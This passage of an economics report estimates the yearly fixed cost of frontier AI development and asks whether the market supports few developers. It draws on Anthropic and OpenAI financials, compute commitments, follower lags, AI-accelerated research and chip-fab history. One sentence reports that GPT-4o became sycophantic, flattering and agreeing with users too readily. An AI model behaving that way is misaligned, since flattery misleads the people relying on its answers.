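| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement up to June to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. That capacity ran short in the third quarter, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Sacra reports that the company gave this as the main reason for its lower margin. Anthropic's average cost therefore falls while it has spare capacity and jumps when it has to buy more at short notice, rather than following the smooth curve c + F/q.

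Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments, as at OpenAI. Its operating loss was $693 million in the first half and $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, in the third quarter. Sales therefore covered nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2026, which was far from true of OpenAI in 2025.

In the free-entry models, firms that just break even indicate that the market is full. Breaking even is a less reliable sign for Anthropic because it chooses how much to spend on research. It could have made a large profit in 2026 by spending less, at the risk of falling behind in 2027.

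The two companies' revenues are also not quite comparable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to the models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the money customers pay through these partners as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of such sales and didn't pay for the compute. Anthropic's method makes both its revenue and its costs look larger.

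*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates the trend from these figures. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending was nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, from a higher starting point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 fits that testimony.

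### Long-term compute commitments

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. Press totals for these commitments range from under $600 billion to about $900 billion, because reporters counted different things on different dates.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest total for Anthropic's commitments. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) uses a draft of the prospectus and includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Without those deals, its total is about $600 billion, close to Tully's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the published prospectus and puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

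Anthropic's own figure is the best one for the total, and it is higher than any of these. The company reported $895.4 billion in an early November amendment and $900.9 billion in the next one, on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total covers all its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute and the infrastructure around it.

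Some of the growth came from larger commitments to the same suppliers. In the draft, the Google contract was $111 billion and the Microsoft contract was $31 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that they were at least $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion in the amended filing. These increases explain only about $24 billion of the gap between Tully's total and the filing's. Most of the rest is probably from contracts outside the seven Tully counted.

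Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion, and must pay that $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Nobody has published the equivalent share of the $900.9 billion, but it is at least 49 percent if that total includes all seven contracts. Payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are due only as those companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

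An estimate of yearly cost depends more on when Anthropic's commitments fall due than on their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, nearly 80 percent more than its annualized third-quarter compute spending. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

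Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. Even so, commitments this large make losses less likely to drive a developer out of the market, because a developer that owes most of its compute bill anyway saves little by stopping its research.

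Until now Anthropic has rented nearly all its computing capacity. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while holding $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate. Chips make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so buying them will require far more capital. But a developer can resell chips it owns, so less of its spending is sunk than under a lease it cannot cancel.

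### The cost of one model and the cost of one year

Training a model is now a small part of the cost of frontier development. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took "considerably less", and the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

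A rough conversion into dollars needs a few assumptions. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of that, and the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Then

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours × $2.50 = about $175 million

Ten runs of this size would cost $1.75 billion, about 9 percent of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. If the chips ran at half that efficiency, which is quite possible in reinforcement learning, the share would be 19 percent.

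Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the models. A reply to backslashN's post notes that the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One run ten times as large would add another $1.75 billion at the first efficiency, but final runs would still make up well under half of the compute bill.

The rest of the R&D compute goes to research into what to train. A developer can't avoid this research by training one good model and stopping, because the model won't stay competitive for long. Anthropic, for example, followed Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within three months. The fixed cost that limits the number of frontier developers is therefore the cost of a year of research.

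### Revenue growth and the technology giants' budgets

The revenue that has to cover these costs is growing fast. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks AI companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

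Growth may have slowed since then. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, barely above the figure reported for July. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when rivals' models were relatively stronger, and expects growth to pick up again.

In Sutton's model, spending on quality rises in proportion to revenue, which keeps the number of firms constant. So far the leaders' costs have risen more slowly than their revenue. OpenAI's research spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025 while its revenue grew 3.5-fold. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, while its revenue was about 13 times as high. If that continued, the market would gradually have room for more developers. But in the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill rose 76 percent on the previous quarter while its revenue rose 46 percent. Both companies also started with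 compute costs above their revenue, so costs could hardly have grown as fast as revenue.

The largest technology companies seem able to afford frontier development. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Bogaart and colleagues found in June that capital spending by the big cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. A research programme costing $25 billion a year would equal about 11 percent of Amazon's capital budget and 17 percent of Meta's. Yet both companies are followers, so something other than a lack of money is probably holding them back.

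These budgets pay for buildings and chips that last longer than a year, so they don't measure the annual cost of frontier development. Adding them to the developers' compute bills would also double-count the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI rent.

The independent developers depend on investors, who were willing to fund them in 2026. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before selling shares to the public, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on frontier compute.

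### The yearly fixed cost of one frontier developer

Estimating F requires separating R&D compute from inference, but Anthropic's published totals combine them. Inference margins offer a way to separate the two. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent, according to R&D World. SemiAnalysis later put the margin on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, above 85 percent.

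**The middle estimate of development cost is $25 billion a year.** It assumes a margin of 70 percent, so inference takes 30 percent of revenue, or $5.1 billion in Anthropic's third quarter. That leaves $4.8 billion of the quarter's compute spending for R&D, or $19 billion a year. Anthropic's operating margin for the quarter, before share-based pay and donations, was 15 percent, which implies other costs of about $18 billion a year, including sales, administration and the cloud partners' share of revenue. If a third of these other costs goes to research staff and data, that adds $6 billion a year.

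**The low estimate is $10 billion.** It uses Anthropic's average for the first nine months of 2026 instead of the expensive third quarter, and assumes that inference takes 40 percent of revenue, to allow for free users and idle capacity. R&D compute is then about $7 billion a year. The other $3 billion covers research staff and data, and matches Epoch AI's estimate for all of Anthropic's staff and other costs in 2025.

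**The high estimate is $40 billion.** In 2025, 62 percent of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were for research. The same share of its planned $50 billion for 2026 is $31 billion. Its other research costs add $9 billion if they stay at their 2025 level. Those other costs have probably risen, but the research share of compute has probably fallen as sales grew, so the two errors partly cancel.

| $ billion a year, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
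|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute, including final training runs | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| Research staff and data | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Yearly fixed cost | 10 | 25 | 40 |

The middle figure is sensitive to the inference margin. At a margin of 85 percent, Anthropic's R&D compute would cost $29 billion a year instead of $19 billion, and the total would be $35 billion. None of the figures includes spending on sales and marketing, part of which is also fixed. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025.

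Google publishes no separate accounts for its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about as much computing power as OpenAI, though with wide uncertainty, and that Anthropic had much less than either. Google's yearly cost is therefore probably nearer the high figure. Anthropic reached the frontier with less computing power, which suggests that the low and middle figures are also plausible estimates of the cost of staying there.

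The estimated number of firms depends heavily on F. Using the $175 million cost of a single training run in the square-root formula, instead of $25 billion, would multiply the answer by 12. The $25 billion figure will also date quickly. If research spending tripled in 2027, as OpenAI's total compute spending has been doing each year, even the low estimate would reach $30 billion.

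## Whether leaders pull away or followers keep up

A research programme costing about $25 billion a year is easier to pay for with 500 million customers than with 5 million. Leaders may also gain from their users' data, from control of chips and distribution, and from AI that speeds up their research. But followers can copy much of what the leaders discover, and several have stayed within about half a year of the best models.

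### The natural monopoly debate

According to Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022, before GPT-4 came out, that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, because training is expensive and answering a question is cheap. They added that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Among less capable models they expected intense competition, partly because Meta and others were already giving models away.

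By November 2024 many laboratories had caught up with GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra reframed the argument as a comparison of two growth rates. The market can support fewer developers if the cost of a leading model rises faster than the market, and more if the market grows faster. They thought it unclear which would grow faster. Spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year, and they noted that simply extrapolating this trend could imply trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade.

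That extrapolation hasn't held for single training runs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Tripling that figure every year gives $3.5 billion for 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year used roughly $175 million of compute or less. Annual research spending has grown much more than the cost of single runs, though Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster.

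In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, written for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) designed a formal test for natural monopoly. They adapted general criteria to the way companies produce foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses), then applied them to the market of the time. The test covers pre-trained models, which have finished the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text.

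Much of the competition has since moved to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built its latest model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the reinforcement learning. A test of pre-trained models alone would not measure the training that brought Moonshot close to the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly. Their first reason is that the fixed cost of training is small relative to the market. They put the training cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion. They compare these costs with OpenAI's inference cost, perhaps $5 billion a year, and its 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. The speculated cost of GPT-5 is about 8 percent of that revenue.

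The figures leave out most research spending. OpenAI's research and development cost 147 percent of its revenue in 2025. For Anthropic, the middle estimate of $25 billion a year equals 37 percent of annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Goldstein and Salib say that heavy investment in research and growth probably explains the developers' losses. But they don't count this research as part of the fixed cost, though a developer must pay for it every year to stay at the frontier.

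A much larger market could still make the fixed cost small relative to revenue. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which, by 2045, four leading companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but keep only about 1 percent, or $100 billion, as profit, because competition holds prices close to the cost of running the models. If that margin also had to pay for research, it would cover the 2026 cost four times over, but not a research budget of even 5 percent of revenue. The scenario therefore works only if research spending stops growing with the market, whereas Sutton's theory predicts that it will keep growing.

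Their second reason is that a developer can match the best model six months later for far less money. Such a developer is a follower under the three-month limit, and it can spend less only because another company has already paid to find out what works. A market with one leader and ten low-cost followers would have plenty of price competition but only one frontier developer. Vipra and Korinek predicted something close to this in 2023, so the two sides disagree less about followers than their papers' titles suggest.

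### User data

The second argument for concentration is about data. Goldstein and Salib report that Narechania and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, expect a feedback loop in which users' questions and corrections become training data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. The first company in the market collects this data before any competitor can, so a small early lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

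The strength of the loop depends on how quickly extra data loses value. Suppose a developer wants to know how often users accept a certain kind of answer, and the true rate is 50 percent. With 10,000 responses the typical sampling error is 0.5 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.05 points. A rival with a hundred times as many users therefore reduces its typical error by less than half a point. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that when returns to data fall fast enough, learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind.

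Too much of this data can also make a model worse. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, which Goldstein and Salib blame on too much training on users' preferences.

Their main objection is that developers now improve models mostly in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. Engineers build virtual environments with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the successful ones. The scarce inputs are good environments and the compute to run them, and a developer can have both without many users. Moonshot's latest model, for example, received substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Maier.

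The state of the race also suggests that user data is not decisive. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but OpenAI has been unable to stay more than a few weeks ahead of Anthropic and Google. Meta is a follower even though its social networks reach billions of people.

User data could become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's hands, because no virtual environment is good enough to learn in. Coding agents may make user data important sooner, since a user who accepts or rejects a finished change gives clear feedback on a long piece of work. A developer with many paying agent users would collect more of this feedback than its rivals.

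The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that newcomers can use open datasets and buy commercial ones in a competitive market. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, are less confident, because the courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. If developers need licences, a small seller will pay as much for them as a large one, so licensing will add to fixed costs.

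Popularity helps a developer even when it doesn't improve the model. Korinek and Vipra point out that users tend to stay with the product they know, which makes it much harder for a competitor to win them over. The developer can spend the money from these users on research.

### Chips, cloud and distribution

Azoulay and colleagues (2024) also expected a few large companies to dominate, but for a different reason. They start from the idea that an inventor profits only if it can keep the invention to itself or controls complementary assets, which are the other things needed to turn an invention into a product. Because knowledge about AI spreads, they put more weight on the assets. The six they list are computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and the feedback loop from users. If established companies control these, newcomers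 can build applications on other companies' models but can't develop competing models.

Compute is the easiest of the six to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much each large developer had at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The shares in the table assume that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
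|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | about 11% |
| Anthropic | more than 1 million | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | about 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together | uncertain | about 15% |

The five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Google owned about a quarter of it, but Google DeepMind shares that with Google's cloud customers and with services such as search and advertising. Epoch AI calls all these figures tentative. They also leave out the capacity that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which could add roughly a quarter to each of those two companies' figures.

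Anthropic thus reached the frontier with about 6 or 7 percent of the world's AI compute. If that was enough, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have supplied about 15 developers of its size. The physical supply of chips did not limit the number of frontier developers to three.

That could change quickly. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, two leaders that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and keep up this pace have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. At 40 percent, each would have a fifth, leaving room for at most five developers of that size. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless chip production sped up a great deal.

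Revenue helps the leaders buy this compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate partway through 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter figures suggest that the flywheel has slowed since then.

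The leaders' purchases also make compute more expensive for everyone else. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Moonshot, one of the followers, trained a model that people wanted but had to turn away new subscribers in July because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. Krywko suggests that Moonshot published the model's weights partly to get around this shortage, because other companies could then run the model on their own chips.

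Cloud companies have so far mostly chosen to sell compute to independent developers rather than use their control of it against them. Google competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI and rents computing capacity to both. Amazon also supplies both and trains its own models. xAI has rented Anthropic an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second. For a company with spare chips, rent from a rival is more certain than the profit it might make by training a better model.

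Dependence on one supplier has also become less of a risk. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, was developing competing models and could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. In April 2026 it and Microsoft amended their agreement to make exclusive terms non-exclusive, according to a timeline published by kube-dojo. A developer with several suppliers is harder to shut out, although Google or Amazon could still decide at renewal that its own laboratory needs the chips more.

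Control of distribution has mattered less than Azoulay and colleagues expected. They thought owners of browsers and messaging apps could make their own models the default, as they have done with search engines. Microsoft and Meta have such products but are not at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about Google. In 2017 it had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Distribution probably helps a company sell a model that is already good enough, and so helps pay for the next one.

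### How followers copy

The cheapest way for a follower to catch up is to wait, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. These gains in algorithmic efficiency spread through published papers, open models and people who change jobs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a faster decline in the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI, about 47 percent every quarter over the past three years. That figure is more about using models than training them, and it may reflect cheaper chips and lower margins as well as better methods.

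The table shows what a follower would pay, as a share of the original cost, if either rate applied to its costs.

| Delay behind the leader | Cost halves every eight months | Cost falls 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 53% |
| 6 months | 59% | 28% |
| 12 months | 35% | 8% |
| 21 months | 16% | 1% |

At the slower rate, a developer that waits six months still pays about 60 percent of the original cost, which is hard to call cheap. Goldstein and Salib's best-known example involves a much longer delay. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, a twentieth of GPT-4's cost, but V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that, now that the research exists, anyone can train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That is true, but V3 was already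 behind OpenAI's best model in late 2024.

A follower can save more by accepting a slightly worse model. Performance follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute. Suppose a model's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute then has an error about 12 percent higher. Whether the leader's extra spending was worthwhile depends on how much more customers will pay for the better model.

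Followers can also learn directly from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case, Alpaca, which researchers trained on the outputs of a closed model. The method works only once the rival has made its model available, so it can shorten a follower's lag but can't put the follower ahead. If a leader keeps its best model for internal use, followers can't distil it.

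Experienced staff know things about training that rivals can't learn from a model's outputs. Azoulay and colleagues compare parts of model training to a craft, in which people learn by trial and error which settings and data will work. Such knowledge is hard to write down, so rivals get it by hiring. Korinek and Vipra add that the best researchers want to work where the compute is, so a newcomer has to pay them a premium to leave a leader. Meta tried this on a large scale in 2025, offering enormous pay packages and promising industry-leading compute. A year later, its best model was still about six months behind the leaders when it came out.

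Open weights save a follower the most work, because the follower can start from a finished model. Azoulay and colleagues treat the leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023 as a natural experiment. Meta had planned to share the weights only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them online. Within a month, outsiders had made versions that followed instructions, ran on ordinary computers or were trained on human feedback. By the end of the year, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups used Llama or its direct descendants.

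A leaked internal Google memo concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors, and claimed that outsiders were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. But Azoulay and colleagues also note that Llama didn't stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Llama's leak led to many more models behind the frontier, but no new frontier developer.

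### How far behind followers are

Estimates of the followers' lag in late 2026 range from about three months to seven. Raschka calculated the shortest, 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla reported that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026.

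The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the same Kimi model trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different years. Once the best models all do well on an old test, it no longer separates them, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

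Cybersecurity may be a poor guide to other fields in future. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. Epoch AI published its estimate before that model came out, so the reduction can't explain the six to seven months, but later comparisons will reflect both what followers can't do and what they chose to remove.

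A lag of three to seven months is short enough to affect prices. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, though OpenAI also sells more expensive models. Cloutier and colleagues think models like Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, and they describe investors' fear that such models will destroy the leaders' margins.

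The leaders have nevertheless kept most of the revenue. Stewart reports an estimate by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu that Moonshot and DeepSeek each earn about $1 billion a year, compared with $40 billion at OpenAI and $65 billion at Anthropic. Differences in quality can't fully explain the gap, because when a company such as Fireworks runs an open-weight model for its customers, much of the money goes to Fireworks rather than the model's developer. By August, Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

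A follower with open weights can take business from the leaders without earning enough to join them. Moonshot's yearly revenue is a tenth of even the low estimate of what frontier development costs, so its lag of only 93 days is surprising. The explanation is probably partly that matching the leaders three months later costs much less than leading, and partly that the true lag is longer, given how far Kimi's score fell when Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests.

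### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version, which then speeds up work on the one after that. The leader could keep extending its lead as long as further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. Their evidence in 2024 was little more than Google's announcement that AI was producing over a quarter of its new code.

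*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures that acceleration directly. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.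 That would mean AI alone has raised the pace by about 70 percent.

The measurement mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined work may be slower. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

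A company that speeds up may not be pulling away, because its rivals may be speeding up too. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If that difference were real and lasted, Anthropic would gain about four months on the field every year. But METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. By early December, OpenAI and Google were still within about five weeks of the best public model, so no such gap had appeared in released models.

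A feedback loop also doesn't by itself lengthen a follower's lag. Suppose better models speed up research enough that every developer's score doubles each year, and a follower starts three months behind. When the leader scores 100, the follower scores 84. A year later they score 200 and 168, so the gap has doubled from 16 points to 32. But the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader, because it goes through the same stages at the same speed.

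For the lag to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't have three months later. Compute is the most likely one. If AI systems do much of the research, the number of AI researchers a company has depends on how many chips it can spare to run them. A follower with a tenth of the compute would have about a tenth as many, and hiring a few talented people wouldn't make up the difference. The leader could also keep its best models for its own use, since rivals can use any model it sells to speed up their own research.

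Secrecy is another possible advantage. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. Nobody outside the company can tell how long such knowledge stays secret. It can still leak when staff change jobs or rivals study a new model. But if AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know each result, and discoveries could take longer to leak.

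### Which mechanisms change the number of frontier developers

A mechanism changes the number of frontier developers if it changes what it costs to stay within three months of the best model, or how much money is left for the companies that do. The square-root formula for quantity competition shows why copying can raise or lower that number. In the earlier example, customers spend 100, the fixed cost is 4 and the market supports five firms.

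If followers win half of that spending with cheap models that are six months old, the frontier developers share the remaining 50. Since √(50/4) is about 3.5, the number that can survive falls to three. Copying among the leaders raises the number instead. If published ideas and staff moves halve the cost of staying at the frontier, √(100/2) is about 7, so the market can hold seven.

The fixed cost of research and access to compute are most likely to limit the number of frontier developers. A company that can't pay for the research or rent enough chips can't stay at the frontier, however good its ideas are. Rapid revenue growth has made the research easier to pay for since 2025, and cloud companies' willingness to supply their rivals has made chips easier to rent. User data, habit and distribution now mostly affect profits. They help a developer sell more of a model that others can match, and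 would affect the number of developers only if the extra income paid for research that rivals couldn't afford.

AI-driven research will probably affect profits before it affects the number of frontier developers. If followers stay the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the gap in quality, so customers have more reason to pay for the best model. AI-driven research would also reduce the number of frontier developers if the leader's extra compute or unreleased models put followers more months behind. At the end of 2026, it has more potential than any other mechanism to leave one developer in front, but there is no sign of this yet in the lags between the leaders' public models.

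## How other capital-intensive industries consolidated

The makers of chips, cars and airliners also had to spend more on each generation of product, and most dropped out of the competition to make the newest ones. In the best-known cases, two or three companies remained after twenty to thirty years. Some of the others went bankrupt or sold themselves to a rival, but many survived by selling older products.

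### Chip factories

Each generation of chip factory, or fab, is named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors, so a chip does more computing for its cost. The industry reached 130 nanometres in 2001 and 7 nanometres in 2018.

*The Intelligence Consolidation* (tmychow) argues that AI laboratories will consolidate as chip foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) did. It uses a popular statistic that 26 foundries could produce the 130-nanometre generation and only three could produce 7 nanometres. The figure of three is right, but 26 is doubtful. Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021) cites a count of 18 chipmakers with 130-nanometre fabs in 2001, many of which made chips to sell under their own names. *Moore's Law Under Attack* (Ezell, 2021) gives almost 30 leading-edge manufacturers around 2000 and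 five in 2021, but two of the five make memory chips.

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) lists 72 chipmakers at 130 nanometres or below. The count is this high because it includes every company that had or planned such capacity in 2019, even those that reached 130 nanometres years after the leaders. The number falls to 26 at 45 nanometres, 12 at 16, five at 10 and three at 7. A reasonable starting count of companies at the leading edge in 2001 is 18 to 30.

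Khan and Flynn, citing Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018), explain the chipmakers' exits by the rising cost of production, which only very large sales could cover. According to Computer System Design Lab lecture slides that summarise a later version of Thompson and Spanuth's work, the cost of a fab rose 13 percent a year between 1996 and 2016, while the market grew 5 percent a year. At those rates, a chipmaker with sales of $2 billion in 1996 would have sales of $5.3 billion twenty years later, while the cost of a new fab would rise from $1 billion to $11.5 billion.

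Machines account for up to 80 percent of the cost of a chip factory, or fab, and each generation of chips needs more complex ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Its newest model costs more than $400 million, according to the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE). Research also became slower and more expensive. After about 2011, chipmakers needed 30 months or more for a full new generation, compared with 18 previously.

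In 2017 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC announced plans for a 3-nanometre fab costing $20 billion. Only five chip companies were forecast to sell more than that in 2020, according to Ezell's table: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron. Ezell counts the same five as the only companies still manufacturing at the leading edge. Success at the leading edge also raises sales, so this overlap doesn't prove that size came first, but a company with $5 billion in annual sales could not have built that fab on its own.

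The chip figures allow a rough test of the formulas for the number of firms. If costs and sales grew at the same rates from 2001 to 2020, fab costs rose about tenfold and sales about two and a half times. The square-root formula then predicts a fall from 18 firms to nine. The cruder method of dividing sales by the size of an efficient plant predicts four or five. The actual number was three, so the square-root formula predicted too many firms here, although it had predicted too few in small towns.

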